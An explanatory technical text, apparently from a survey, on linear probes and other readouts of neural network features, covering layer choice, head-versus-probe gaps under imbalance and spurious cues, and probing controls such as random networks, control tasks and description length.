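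Coarser distinctions emerged in earlier layers. A probe that separated animals from objects stopped improving around layer 124, while the 300-class probe improved until the end. In a vision transformer with 24 blocks, improvement stopped at blocks 11 and 18, respectively. The transformer's clusters began to match the labels several blocks before the probe stopped improving, so a late jump is not a general property of deep networks.

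### Where the last layer is not the best

All the networks so far learned from class labels, and the readouts mostly tested those same classes. Scores often change differently across layers when a network learns a different task. Doimo also examined iGPT, which learns without labels to predict an image's pixels one after another. The share of neighbours from the same class rose to 35% at layer 20, in the middle of the network, and dropped to zero by the end.

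Language models show a similar pattern. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested features from every layer of several models on 32 tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, including classification, clustering, re-ranking search results and judging whether two sentences have similar meanings. In nearly every task, some middle layer scored higher than the last one. The average improvement was between 2% and 16%, depending on the model, and the best layer was often about halfway through. Many of these tasks compare features by distance without fitting a classifier, so the last layer may still contain information that a linear probe could use.

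*Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares the layers of image encoders on tasks that need a prediction for each part of an image. Its main encoder, PE-core, has 50 layers and learned by matching images and videos to their captions. AIMv2 learned by generating captions, and DINOv2 learned from images alone. The table gives the best layer's score and position, and the last layer's score. Lower scores are better for depth estimation.

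| Encoder | Tracking objects in video | Labelling image regions | Depth error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PE-core | 56.8 (layer 32 of 50), last 42.8 | 41.5 (layer 44), last 38.6 | 0.249 (layer 39), last 0.309 |
| AIMv2 | 54.7 (layer 13 of 24), last 29.3 | 41.6 (layer 20), last 31.9 | 0.311 (layer 16), last 0.326 |
| DINOv2 | 58.5 (layer 40 of 40), last 58.5 | 48.7 (layer 37), last 48.4 | 0.279 (layer 27), last 0.290 |

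DINOv2 estimates depth better than PE-core when both are read out from their last layers, but PE-core does better when each is read out from its best layer. The best layer also depends on the task, even within a single network such as PE-core.

### The last layers specialise

The usual explanation is that the last layers convert general features into the ones the training objective requires. For example, if the objective is to predict the next word, the output must distinguish between possible next words, and other properties of the text matter only as far as they help with that. When the objective is classification and the readout tests the same classes, this specialisation helps the readout, which explains why scores rise through the layers of supervised networks.

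Bolya and colleagues traced PE-core's drop in tracking performance to a change at layer 33, where a few background patches become "global tokens" that every other patch draws on. In earlier layers, each image patch mostly draws information from nearby patches. The global tokens help to summarise the image for comparison with a caption, but the tracking test needs features that stay specific to their location, because it matches patches between video frames without training anything.

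They also attached a language model to layer 41, 47 or 50 and trained the encoder further. The scores for questions about text and charts in images were 65.5, 65.9 and 56.6, respectively. The last layer was best for writing captions, the task closest to the original training, with scores of 112.8, 115.7 and 116.7.

The strongest evidence that depth itself doesn't make the last layer worse comes from changing the training objective. Bolya and colleagues trained PE-core's last layer to reproduce the network's own features from layer 41 and to follow object outlines from SAM 2.1, a separate segmentation model. The last layer then became the best for tracking, with a score of 61.5. Some of this gain must come from SAM 2.1, since no layer had scored that high before.

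Skean and colleagues put more weight on autoregressive training, in which a model predicts each piece of the input from the previous ones. On ImageNet, accuracy rose up to the last layer in four vision transformers trained without this objective (a supervised ViT, BEiT, DINOv2 and MAE). The accuracy of AIM, which predicts image patches in sequence, peaked in the middle layers.

They connect the middle-layer peak to compression, which they measure by the entropy of the features within a text, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. The term pᵢ is the share of the features' total squared size that lies along the i-th principal direction, so the entropy is low when a few directions dominate. It dips sharply in the middle layers of Pythia, an autoregressive language model, but much less in Mamba and BERT. Middle layers beat the last layer in all the architectures they tested, so the peak doesn't require a sharp dip. Autoregression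 can't fully explain the peak either, because BERT also has one and isn't autoregressive.

How scores change from layer to layer may also depend on where researchers cut the network. With MAE and DINOv2, they discard the extra layers after self-supervised pre-training. Those layers may be the most specialised, and a profile of the encoder leaves them out.

### Choosing the best of many layers

Choosing the best layer on the test data inflates its score, just as choosing the best probe settings does. With 24 equally good layers, a true accuracy of 50% and 1,000 test examples, the best layer's score could overstate its accuracy by up to about 3.1 points on average. The last layer's score doesn't have this bias, because nobody chose that layer for its test score.

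Margins of this size occur in published results. *Does Representation Matter?* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of the same benchmark, reports that the average score rose from 49.8% at the last layer to 53.3% at the best layer for Pythia 410M, from 46.9% to 50.9% for Mamba 130M, and from 64.7% to 66.8% for LLM2Vec 8B. Selection could account for a noticeable part of these gains if the best layer was chosen separately for each task. If one layer was instead chosen for its average over all 32 tasks, much of the noise would cancel, and the bias in the example above would shrink to about half a point.

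The same study reports that a layer other than the last scored best in 96.6% of tasks for Pythia 410M and in 100% for the other two models. This is much weaker evidence against the last layer than it looks, because Pythia 410M has 24 layers. If they were all equally good, chance would put the best score in another layer in 23 of every 24 tasks, or 95.8%.

Layer selection can't plausibly explain PE-core's 14-point drop in tracking, or the 16% gain at the top of the range in *Layer by Layer*. Smaller margins could come from selection, which can be avoided by choosing the layer on validation data and scoring only that layer on the test set. A fair comparison between encoders also needs the same layer search for each, just as it needs the same tuning.

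## When does a readout beat the network's own classifier?

A positive readout gap means that a simple classifier is more accurate than the network's own head when both use the same features. This is often because the head makes poor use of good features, but a head that is poor for the test data can still be ideal for its training data.

### The right cut for the wrong mix

Suppose an encoder produces a single feature z with a variance of 1 in each of two classes. The mean is −1 for the common class and +1 for the rare one, and the training data contain 99 common examples for every rare one. If both classes are Gaussian, the log-odds of the rare class are

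log [P(rare | z) / P(common | z)] = 2z − log 99.

The ideal head for this mix sets its threshold where the log-odds are zero, at z = (log 99)/2, or about 2.30. It classifies almost every common example correctly but only 9.7% of the rare ones, so it scores about 55% on test data with equal numbers of each class. The prototype readout sets its threshold halfway between the class averages, at zero, and scores 84%, which makes the readout gap 29 points.

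On test data with the original 99:1 mix, the head scores 99% and the prototype readout still scores 84%, so the readout now trails by 15 points, although neither the features nor the classifiers have changed. The only correction the head needs for balanced data is adding log 99, or about 4.6, to the rare class's score.

The result also depends on how a readout weights the classes. A logistic regression fitted to the same 99:1 data would put its boundary at 2.30, as the head does, and there would be no gap between them. If each rare example counted 99 times, the logistic regression would put its boundary at zero and match the prototype readout.

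### Classes with few examples

Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*, found much the same fault in real networks. They used ImageNet-LT, a version of ImageNet with between 5 and 1,280 training images per class, and tested on equal numbers of images from each class. After ordinary training they froze the encoder and tried several replacements for the head, including these:

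- **Prototype readout:** the nearest class average, after scaling the averages to the same length.
- **Retrained head:** a new linear layer, trained for 10 passes with every class equally likely to supply the next example.
- **Rescaled head:** the original weights, with each class's weight vector w_c divided by ‖w_c‖^τ. This keeps the direction of each vector but makes their lengths more equal. Here τ was 0.7.

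These are the accuracies for a ResNeXt-50 network, in per cent, with classes grouped by their number of training images:

| Classifier | Over 100 images | 20–100 images | Under 20 images | All classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original head | 65.9 | 37.5 | 7.7 | 44.4 |
| Prototype readout | 56.6 | 45.3 | 28.1 | 47.3 |
| Retrained head | 61.8 | 46.2 | 27.4 | 49.6 |
| Rescaled head | 59.1 | 46.9 | 30.7 | 49.4 |

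The rescaled head does almost as well as the retrained one without learning new directions, so most of the original head's shortfall came from the lengths of its weight vectors. Kang and colleagues found that common classes had longer vectors, which makes their scores larger and widens the region of feature space that the head assigns to them.

The imbalance seems to have done little harm to the encoder. Training the encoder and head together with more balanced sampling reached 47.2% at best, less than a retrained head on the ordinary features. Training the encoder further along with the new head also gave lower accuracy than keeping it frozen. *Deep Long-Tailed Learning* (2021), a later survey, repeats the conclusions that ordinary random sampling works best for the encoder and that readjusting the head afterwards brings a large improvement.

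### Misleading cues

A head can also put too much weight on a feature that happens to correlate with the label in the training data. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) studied this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* using Waterbirds, a set of photographed birds pasted onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In 95% of the training images, waterbirds appear on water and landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

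They measured worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy for any combination of class and cue. To test the features, they discarded the head and fitted a new one in four steps:

1. Take held-out validation images and keep an equal number from each group.
2. Run them through the frozen encoder and normalise the features.
3. Fit a logistic regression with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which sets many of them to zero.
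4. Repeat with 10 random balanced subsets and average the weights.

| Task | Misleading cue | Worst group, original → new head | Average, original → new head |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | Background | 74.9 → 92.9 | 98.1 → 94.2 |
| CelebA (blond hair or not) | Gender | 46.9 → 88.3 | 95.3 → 91.3 |
| MultiNLI (how two sentences relate) | Words such as "no" | 65.9 → 74.7 | 82.8 → 82.1 |
| CivilComments (toxic or not) | Mentions of identity groups | 55.6 → 70.1 | 92.1 → 87.2 |

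The average weights each group by its share of the training data. The original head scores higher on that measure every time, as it did on the 99:1 mix, because the cue helps on data where it is usually right.

Another experiment supports the diagnosis without refitting. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on Waterbirds images in which the background always matched the bird. With its original head, the network's worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on the normal test set and 94% on the same birds against a plain grey background. For a network trained on Waterbirds, they also found that the score for a whole image was close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone. A strong background score can therefore outweigh a correct bird score, even though the encoder recognises the bird.

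The network may have learned about birds from ImageNet rather than from Waterbirds, since its encoder started from ImageNet weights and ImageNet contains many birds. A new head on an ImageNet encoder that had never trained on Waterbirds reached 88.7% accuracy on the worst group, about four points less than with the fully trained encoder. A new head on an encoder trained on Waterbirds from random weights reached only 53.9%. The CelebA result depends much less on pre-training, since a new head on an encoder trained from random weights still reached 85.0%.

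A new head can't repair every such failure. In one experiment, a small network was trained from scratch on coloured digits in five classes, each with a usual colour. When 95% of training images had the usual colour, worst-group accuracy was 40.8% with the original head and 91.6% with a new one. When all of them did, it was 0% with the original head and 77.3% with a new one, compared with 94.5% for a network trained on digits whose colours carried no information. The new head's advantage over the original therefore grew from 50.8 to 77.3 percentage points, even though the features got worse.

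Reliance on texture is harder to correct with a new readout. When an image had the shape of one object and the texture of another, an ImageNet network classified it by shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining the last layer on images without their normal texture raised this to 34.0%, but training the whole network on such images raised it to 81.4%.

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested last-layer retraining on medical data and found that it can improve worst-group accuracy but remains susceptible to misleading cues. A positive gap therefore shows that the old head could have been better, but the new head may still rely on those cues.

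### When the encoder moves on

In continual learning, a network learns several tasks in sequence, usually without access to the earlier data. Its accuracy on old tasks often drops sharply, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The drop could come from an encoder that no longer separates the old classes or from a classifier head that no longer fits the changed features.

*Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (2022) separates the two by fitting the best linear classifier for the old task before and after the new task:

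representation forgetting = probe accuracy before − probe accuracy after.

Suppose head accuracy on the old task falls from 90% to 40%, while probe accuracy falls from 91% to 85%. Representation forgetting is then 6 points, and most of the 50-point loss comes from the mismatch between head and encoder. In the paper's experiments on several standard benchmarks, representation forgetting was often small even in networks trained with no protection against forgetting. These networks were sometimes comparable to protected ones, especially over longer sequences of tasks.

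*A Comprehensive Survey of Forgetting in Deep Learning Beyond Continual Learning* (2023) likewise notes that low accuracy on old tasks doesn't necessarily mean that the features changed much. For unsupervised continual learning, it favours comparing the features directly with centred kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity measure. But stretching the feature space can lower CKA without affecting the accuracy of the best linear probe, so a low value shows that the features have changed, but not whether they have lost any class information.

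*iCaRL* (2016), a method for learning new classes over time, avoids the outdated head by using prototypes for prediction. It stores a few exemplars of each class and uses their average features as the prototypes. Whenever the encoder changes, one can update the prototypes by running the exemplars through it again, whereas only further training can update a head's weight vector for an old class. According to *Revisiting Distillation and Incremental Classifier Learning* (2018), iCaRL's developers claimed that this rule gives better results than the head trained along with the network. The exemplar averages only approximate the true class averages, so the prototype readout could in principle do better still.

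### Averaging networks from unlike clients

Federated learning trains a shared network on data that stay with many owners, called clients. In the standard method, FedAvg, a server sends out the current network, each client trains it on its own data, and the server averages the trained weights. FedAvg works much less well when the clients' data contain different classes.

*Mechanistic Evidence for Preserved-but-Misaligned Representations in Non-IID FedAvg* (2026) used readouts to find out what the averaging damages. The experiments had 10 clients and 100 rounds of averaging, and a setting α controlled how evenly the classes were spread over the clients. In the main experiments, pruning removed up to 99.9% of the weights, which made the networks easier to analyse. After training, the researchers fitted a linear probe to the frozen features of the shared network, using the clients' data pooled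 together. They also tried retraining the existing head on just 200 images, 20 from each class. These are the CIFAR-10 accuracies for a small convolutional network:

| Spread of classes over clients | Head | Linear probe | Head retrained on 200 images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Even | 68.3 | 68.5 | 65.9 |
| α = 0.5 | 63.8 | 67.5 | 64.0 |
| α = 0.2 | 55.5 | 66.9 | 60.9 |
| α = 0.05 (very uneven) | 43.1 | 64.7 | 53.3 |

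From the first row to the last, the head's accuracy fell by 25.2 points and the probe's by only 3.8, so most of the loss comes from a poorer match between the head and the features. In the last row, the head classified no cats or deer correctly. A plausible cause is the imbalance between pull and push that Yang and colleagues describe, since a client without cats has no examples to pull the cat weights towards cat features.

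Retraining on 200 images recovered only 10.2 points. The paper takes the remaining shortfall as evidence that the encoder had degraded too. It had degraded, but probably much less than the shortfall suggests, because the probe reached 64.7% on the same features. Much of the shortfall must come from retraining briefly on so few images.

In a control without pruning, retraining on 200 images lowered accuracy from 74.2% to 62.7% when classes were evenly spread, although nothing had been wrong with the head. When classes were very uneven, it raised accuracy from 49.9% to 60.7%. The probe scored 74.2% with even classes and 65.8% with uneven ones, so the encoder lost more from uneven classes than it had in the pruned network, but the head still accounted for most of the damage.

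### Following the encoder and the head through training

The studies discussed so far examine networks after training has finished or between tasks. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) tracked the encoder and the head separately throughout training to explain two odd patterns. In delayed generalisation, or "grokking", a network fits its training data early, but its accuracy on new data stays near chance for a long time and then rises quickly. In epoch-wise double descent, test performance improves, gets worse and improves again while the training loss keeps falling.

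They studied delayed generalisation on three artificial tasks, each with a simple fully connected network and a transformer:

- **Modular addition:** given two numbers, predict the remainder when their sum is divided by 113.
- **Permutation composition:** given two reorderings of five objects, predict the result of applying one after the other. There are 120 possible answers.
- **Sparse parity:** given 40 values of +1 or −1, predict the product of three of them. The network isn't told which three.

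One study fitted a linear probe to the last features of each saved state of a network, using the network's own training and test examples and a strong penalty on the probe's weights. It also used two other measures, one of which was the critical dimension. This is roughly the smallest number of dimensions at which a random projection of the features has at least an even chance of leaving the classes linearly separable. A low value means that many different directions separate the classes.

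The other measure, label alignment, compares the matrix of similarities K_ij = φ(xᵢ)·φ(xⱼ) with a matrix that records which pairs of examples share a label. It is high when examples of the same class have similar features. Under idealised conditions, it equals, up to a scaling factor, how fast the loss of a new linear head would initially fall.

The critical dimension fell gradually from early in training. This is evidence against a strict version of an earlier theory, which implies that the encoder learns nothing useful until test accuracy rises, so the critical dimension should stay flat until then. Depending on the task and network, roughly 20% to 80% of the total fall on training examples came before test accuracy began to rise. On test examples the figure was 5% to 50%, so in some cases nearly all the improvement on new data came later. The sparse parity transformer is also weak evidence,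 because it showed delayed generalisation in only one of three runs.

Label alignment was much higher on training examples than on test examples. The difference was typically largest after the network had fitted its training data but before test accuracy rose. During that period, changes to the head mainly helped it fit the training examples. The difference was much smaller in versions of the tasks without delayed generalisation. Chou and colleagues conclude that the head adapts quickly to the training data while the encoder improves slowly, and that the sudden rise in test accuracy hides the encoder's progress.

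They then propose four warning signs that a training run is unhealthy. They call the head the "readout", so their names for the signs differ slightly from those here:

| Sign | Measurement | Where it appeared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overfitted head | The drop from training to test accuracy is much larger for the network than for the probe | MNIST |
| Degrading features | Probe accuracy falls while the critical dimension rises | MNIST, noisy labels |
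| Poor head | The probe is much more accurate than the network | Noisy labels |
| False alignment | The features align better with a false signal than with the true labels | Noisy labels |

Only the third is a positive readout gap in the usual sense. The first compares how well the head and the probe carry over to new data, and the second concerns only the encoder.

The MNIST case is a published example of delayed generalisation on handwritten digits. It used only 1,000 training images and starting weights six times the normal size, and test accuracy eventually reached about 80%. Before test accuracy rose, the network's features were getting worse, with probe accuracy falling and the critical dimension rising. The head was also overfitted. Chou and colleagues call the example spurious because the delay came from a training recipe that had damaged the features and the head. Both problems disappeared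 when they used normal starting weights and 10,000 images, but they changed both at once, so it is unclear which mattered more.

The paper also reports that a support vector machine easily reaches nearly 98% on the same task. This shows that 80% is poor for MNIST, but it doesn't show a gap between a readout and the network's own classifier. The paper doesn't state how many images the support vector machine was trained on. If it was trained on all 60,000, part of its 18-point lead came from having 60 times as much data. The falling probe accuracy is better evidence, because the probe was trained on the same 1,000 images as the network.

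To study double descent, they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with wrong labels on 10% or 20% of the training images. While test accuracy was falling, the critical dimension rose and probe accuracy levelled off. When test accuracy recovered, the features of the training images had become better aligned with the noisy labels than with the true ones. The probe was more accurate than the network on the true labels throughout the comparison. None of these signs appeared without label noise.

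The probe's lead is harder to interpret here than on MNIST. A probe fitted to the true labels would have had corrected labels that the network never received. Even when fitted to the noisy labels, a heavily penalised probe could outperform the network's own classifier because it is less able to memorise individual errors. In that case the gap would still come from a fault in the head, which had fitted the noise.

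### Did the readout have better labels?

A readout may beat the head because it learned from labels the head never had, which is the most serious objection to treating a positive gap as a fault in the head. The comparisons above differ greatly in the extra labels available to the readout.

| Comparison | Labels used by the readout | What the readout had that the head did not |
| --- | --- | --- |
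| Kang and colleagues | The network's training set | Equal weight for every class, except in the rescaled head, which only changes weight lengths |
| Kirichenko and colleagues, main results | Held-out images | New images, and knowledge of which cue each one contains |
| Continual learning probe | Data from the old task | Old labels again, after the network has moved on |
| Federated probe | All clients' training data | The data in one place |
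| Chou and colleagues, delayed generalisation | The network's training set | Nothing new |

The objection is weakest against Kang and colleagues, because their rescaled head needs labels only to choose τ, and choosing τ on the training images gave the same value and the same accuracy as choosing it on validation images.

Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the network's final layer on held-out images, so the extra data could explain some of the gain. But they also refitted it on a balanced part of the original training set, and worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 90.2% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 80.7% on CelebA. Most of the improvement therefore didn't need new images, though it did require knowing each image's group. Held-out images raised the scores further, to 92.9% and 88.3%. One likely reason is that training images form tighter clusters than new ones, so boundaries fitted to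 them work less well on new images.

A readout can also learn to predict something that the network was not trained to predict. In another experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues, each image had an easy digit (0 or 1) in the top half and a harder object in the bottom half. They trained a network on the top halves only, then fitted a new last layer to predict the bottom half from balanced, labelled examples. The new layer's worst-group accuracy was 92.5% for 7s and 9s and 92.1% for coats and dresses, but only 61.4% for cars and trucks.

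They compared this with networks trained on whole images in which the top half always predicted the label. Those networks' own heads scored 0% on the worst group. A new last layer scored about 99% for the 7s and 9s, so training on whole images had helped with those digits. For clothes and vehicles, the new layer did no better than in the control. Nearly all of the 92-point gap for clothes can therefore come from general-purpose features combined with new labels, so the gap doesn't show that the network had learned to recognise coats and then ignored them.

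Giving both sides of a comparison the same advantage can answer the objection. The continual learning study subtracts one probe score from another, and both probes have the old labels. The federated study includes a network whose head should be sound, and pooling the data gave the probe a lead of only 0.2 points on that network. Pooling alone therefore can't explain the probe's 21.7-point lead with very uneven clients.

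### When the readout loses

With a prototype or k-NN readout, a negative gap can mean only that the features are poorly arranged for that readout. Kang and colleagues also tested iNaturalist, a naturally unbalanced set of photographs of 8,142 species. With a ResNet-50, the prototype readout scored 63.1% and the original head 65.8%. Rescaling the head's weights raised its accuracy to 69.3%, so the head still had the usual fault of badly scaled weights. The prototype readout alone would not have revealed this.

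The prototype readout scored 61.0% against the head's 75.7% on species with more than 100 training images, but led by 63.3% to 61.7% on species with fewer than 20. A head trained on many examples of a class can learn directions that account for how those examples vary, which class averages leave out. When examples are few, there is less to learn beyond the average, and the head's bias towards common classes lowers its accuracy more.

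A linear probe should be able to match the network's own classifier head, because the head is also a linear classifier that the probe could have learned. If the two use the same features and labels, a fully fitted probe without a penalty has a training loss at least as low as the head's. The probe can still overfit and do slightly worse on new data, but if it does much worse, the cause is usually a poor fit or a different mix of labels.

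The probe was probably undertrained in the federated study with a small ResNet on CIFAR-10. When the clients had evenly mixed data, the probe scored 54.0% and the head 59.7%. The head still scored 59.4% after fine-tuning on 200 images, so a much better linear classifier than the probe existed. When the clients' data was very uneven, the probe scored 49.4% and the head 34.2%. If the probe was undertrained in both cases, this 15.2-point gap understates how much class information the head failed to use.

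## Does a high readout score show that the network learned the thing?

Suppose a linear probe predicts some label from a network's features with 95% accuracy on held-out data. People might take this as evidence for any of four claims:

1. The features contain enough information to recover the label.
2. A simple rule can recover it.
3. Training put the information there, or put it in that simple form.
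4. The network uses the information to produce its output.

The score directly supports the second claim. It also supports the first, since a simple rule can't recover information that the features don't contain. The third and fourth need other experiments. For example, Kirichenko and colleagues could tell coats from dresses using the features of a network trained only to recognise digits.

### Untrained networks and raw inputs

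To test the third claim, researchers repeat the experiment without the training:

1. Build a network of the same shape and give it new random weights.
2. Run the same inputs through it and take the features from the same layer.
3. Fit the same kind of readout, with its own tuning, and compare the scores.

Another control fits a classifier to the raw inputs, without any network. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (Liang, Cheng and Wajid, 2026) used both controls with eight language models that received engineering sketches as text. One label was the relation between two shapes, such as parallel or tangent, and the other was whether the whole sketch had too few, too many or the right number of constraints. The table gives macro-F1, a score out of 1 that penalises missed cases and false alarms and counts every class equally.

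| Classifier and input | Relation between two shapes | Status of the sketch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance | 0.125 | 0.333 |
| Linear, raw numbers | 0.372 | 0.384 |
| Linear, features of untrained networks | 0.475–0.546 | 0.676–0.690 |
| Linear, features of trained networks | 0.678–0.720 | 0.718–0.739 |
| Boosted decision trees, raw numbers | 0.697 | 0.695 |

The trees did about as well on the raw numbers as the probes did on trained features, so both labels were already recoverable from the input. The networks put this information into a form that a linear probe could use. Random weights alone raised the linear score for the status of the sketch from 0.384 to almost 0.7, so most of the improvement on that label needed no training. Training mattered much more for relations, where it added 0.17 to 0.22. Each architecture had only one random initialisation, so the exact differences are a little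 uncertain.

Liang and colleagues also fitted probes after shuffling the relation labels among the examples. These probes scored about 0.12, which is chance. This rules out a fault such as test data leaking into training, but the control is easy to pass, because probes on the untrained networks would also score at chance with shuffled labels.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, designed a harder control, using arbitrary labels that a probe can learn. They probed ELMo, a language model that gives each word a feature vector depending on its sentence. The real task was to predict each word's part of speech, out of 45 tags. They built the control task as follows:

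1. For each word in the vocabulary, draw one of the 45 tags at random.
2. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the sentence.
3. Train the same kind of probe on these tags and test it on new sentences.

If "cat" draws the tag for adverbs, it is an adverb everywhere. The only way to predict this is to identify the word from its features and remember its tag. A probe that can do so might also get a high score on the real task by memorising each word's usual part of speech. Hewitt and Liang therefore define

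selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large non-linear probe scored 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real task and 21.6 points higher on the random one, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about how ELMo represents parts of speech. Dropout, the most common way to limit such probes, didn't reliably help.

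The layers also ranked differently on accuracy and selectivity. A linear probe was more accurate on the first layer (97.2%, compared with 96.6% on the second) but more selective on the second (31.4, compared with 26.0 on the first). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps a probe with both tasks.

High selectivity may mean that the features themselves encode the property, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) interprets it, but it doesn't mean that training put the property there. When Hewitt and Liang replaced ELMo's context layers with untrained ones, keeping the trained word vectors below them, a linear probe still had 96.3% accuracy and a selectivity of 20.6.

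Low selectivity is ambiguous too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random tags must come from the probe alone. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random tags, although other tests in the paper suggested that this probe had little ability to learn a task by itself. If the features identify each word clearly, they also account for much of the accuracy on random tags.

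The control also has to match the shortcut a probe might take. For words, the shortcut is the word's identity, but in other tasks it can be position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which features from a model's written reasoning would work when transplanted into another run. Features from earlier positions worked more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore gave every example at a position the same random label. Another shuffled the real labels within each position, and all 50 main probes beat it.

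### How many bits do the labels take?

Accuracy doesn't measure how much data or how large a probe was needed to reach it. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, include this effort by treating probing as a problem of sending labels. A sender has the features and labels, and a receiver has only the features. If a probe gives the correct label a probability p, the sender can transmit that label in −log₂ p bits. But the receiver needs the probe too, and the online code accounts for this without sending any weights:

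1. Send the labels of the first 0.1% of the data without a probe, at log₂ K bits each for K classes.
2. Have both sides train the same probe on all the labels sent so far.
3. Use this probe to encode the next block of labels.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with larger and larger blocks until all the labels have arrived.

With t₁ labels in the first block, the total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(block i + 1),

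where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks. Labels that a probe can learn from a few examples get a short code.

Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment with a large non-linear probe. On ELMo's word vectors, before any context layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags (96.3%) than for the real ones (93.7%), so selectivity was negative. Code length gave the correct order, with a shorter code for the real tags (173 kilobits) than for the random ones (302 kilobits). Of the 10 probe designs tested on these vectors, eight gave the wrong order when measured by accuracy, and none did when measured by code length.

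Code length also separated trained features from random ones more clearly than accuracy did. In another part-of-speech experiment, using random weights in ELMo's context layers lowered accuracy only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but lengthened the code from 192 to 294 kilobits. An alternative code, which directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, mostly gave similar results, but for judging whether two phrases refer to the same thing, it gave ELMo's second layer a slightly longer code than the random version.

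### Should one use the most accurate probe?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the preference for simple probes. They take the goal of probing to be the mutual information between the features R and the label T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the features are known. A probe's average loss on new data is H(T | R) plus an error term that is never negative. Subtracting this loss from H(T) therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information between the features and the label, and the probe with the lowest loss gives the tightest bound. On this view, a simple probe just underestimates what the features contain. Pimentel and colleagues also see no reason to penalise memorisation, which they consider part of knowing a language.

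The argument is correct for the first claim, but they also prove an awkward consequence of it. If no two sentences produce identical features, the features identify the sentence, so they carry exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence does. A perfect probe would then reveal facts about language but nothing about the network, and an untrained network that kept every sentence distinct would score the same as a trained one.

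Real probes also fall short of this ideal. In 11 languages, Pimentel and colleagues compared features from the language model BERT with fastText vectors, which are the same for a word in every sentence. BERT features should hold at least as much information about parts of speech, since they also identify the word. But the estimated information was lower for BERT in six languages, which they attribute to the difficulty of fitting probes with limited data. They recommend that future work define and measure ease of extraction instead.

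Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, provide such a definition. They choose a family V of allowed predictors, for example all linear classifiers, and measure how much the best of them gains from seeing X:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average loss that any predictor in V can reach using X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest loss without X. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. If V is restricted, the two can differ. An encrypted message, for example, has the same mutual information with its topic as the plain text, but a reader without the key can use almost none of it.

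In the earlier example of four clusters, where logistic regression performs at chance, the features have zero bits of linearly usable information about the label. After a layer computes z₁z₂, they have one bit of linearly usable information, although the mutual information is one bit both before and after. *Data Checklist* (2024) notes that such a gain is compatible with the data processing inequality.

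In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) reply to Pimentel and colleagues that numbering every sentence would preserve all the mutual information, yet nobody would call the numbers a good representation. This reply seems right for comparing encoders, because the question there is how much a limited probe can extract from each one.

Hewitt and colleagues also measure what features add to a baseline, such as fixed word vectors. They fit one probe to the baseline and features together and another to the baseline alone, then compare their results. For parts of speech, the usual comparison gave ELMo's first layer 0.20 bits more than the word vectors and its second layer 0.16 bits more. When both probes had the word vectors, the gains were 0.22 and 0.20 bits. The gap between the layers fell from 0.04 to 0.02 bits, so about half of the second layer's deficit had come from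 losing information that was already in the word vectors.

### Why random features can pass a linear probe

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, explain why untrained networks do so well. Let z(x) be some property of the input, such as an object's position. Each random feature ψ_ω(x) depends on random settings ω. If z is smooth enough, it equals a weighted average over all the features that the random draw could produce:

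z(x) = E_ω[β(ω) ψ_ω(x)].

A network with d random features contains a sample of them, so a linear probe can use the sample average:

ẑ(x) = (1/d) Σᵢ β(ωᵢ) ψ_ωᵢ(x).

The expected squared error is at most K²R²/d, where K limits the size of the features and R is larger for more complicated properties. Doubling the width d halves this bound, even though none of the features has any special connection to z. The result guarantees only that suitable weights exist, and finding them still requires enough labels.

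Kutluozen and colleagues used a simulation to test how network width affects probe scores. They drew pairs of numbers between −1 and 1, passed each pair through 256 fixed random cosine functions, and fed the results to small two-layer networks. They trained some networks to recover the pair and left others with random weights. They then fitted linear probes and measured R², the share of the variance in the original numbers that the probe explains. For networks with random weights, R² was close to 1 by a width of about 100. Beyond that width, R² could not be used to tell a trained network from an untrained one.

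### Three tests that look beyond the probe

Kutluozen and colleagues propose three further tests. Reverse predictivity turns the probe around and predicts the features from the factors (the properties of interest):

R²_rev = 1 − (variance of the features left unexplained) / (total variance of the features).

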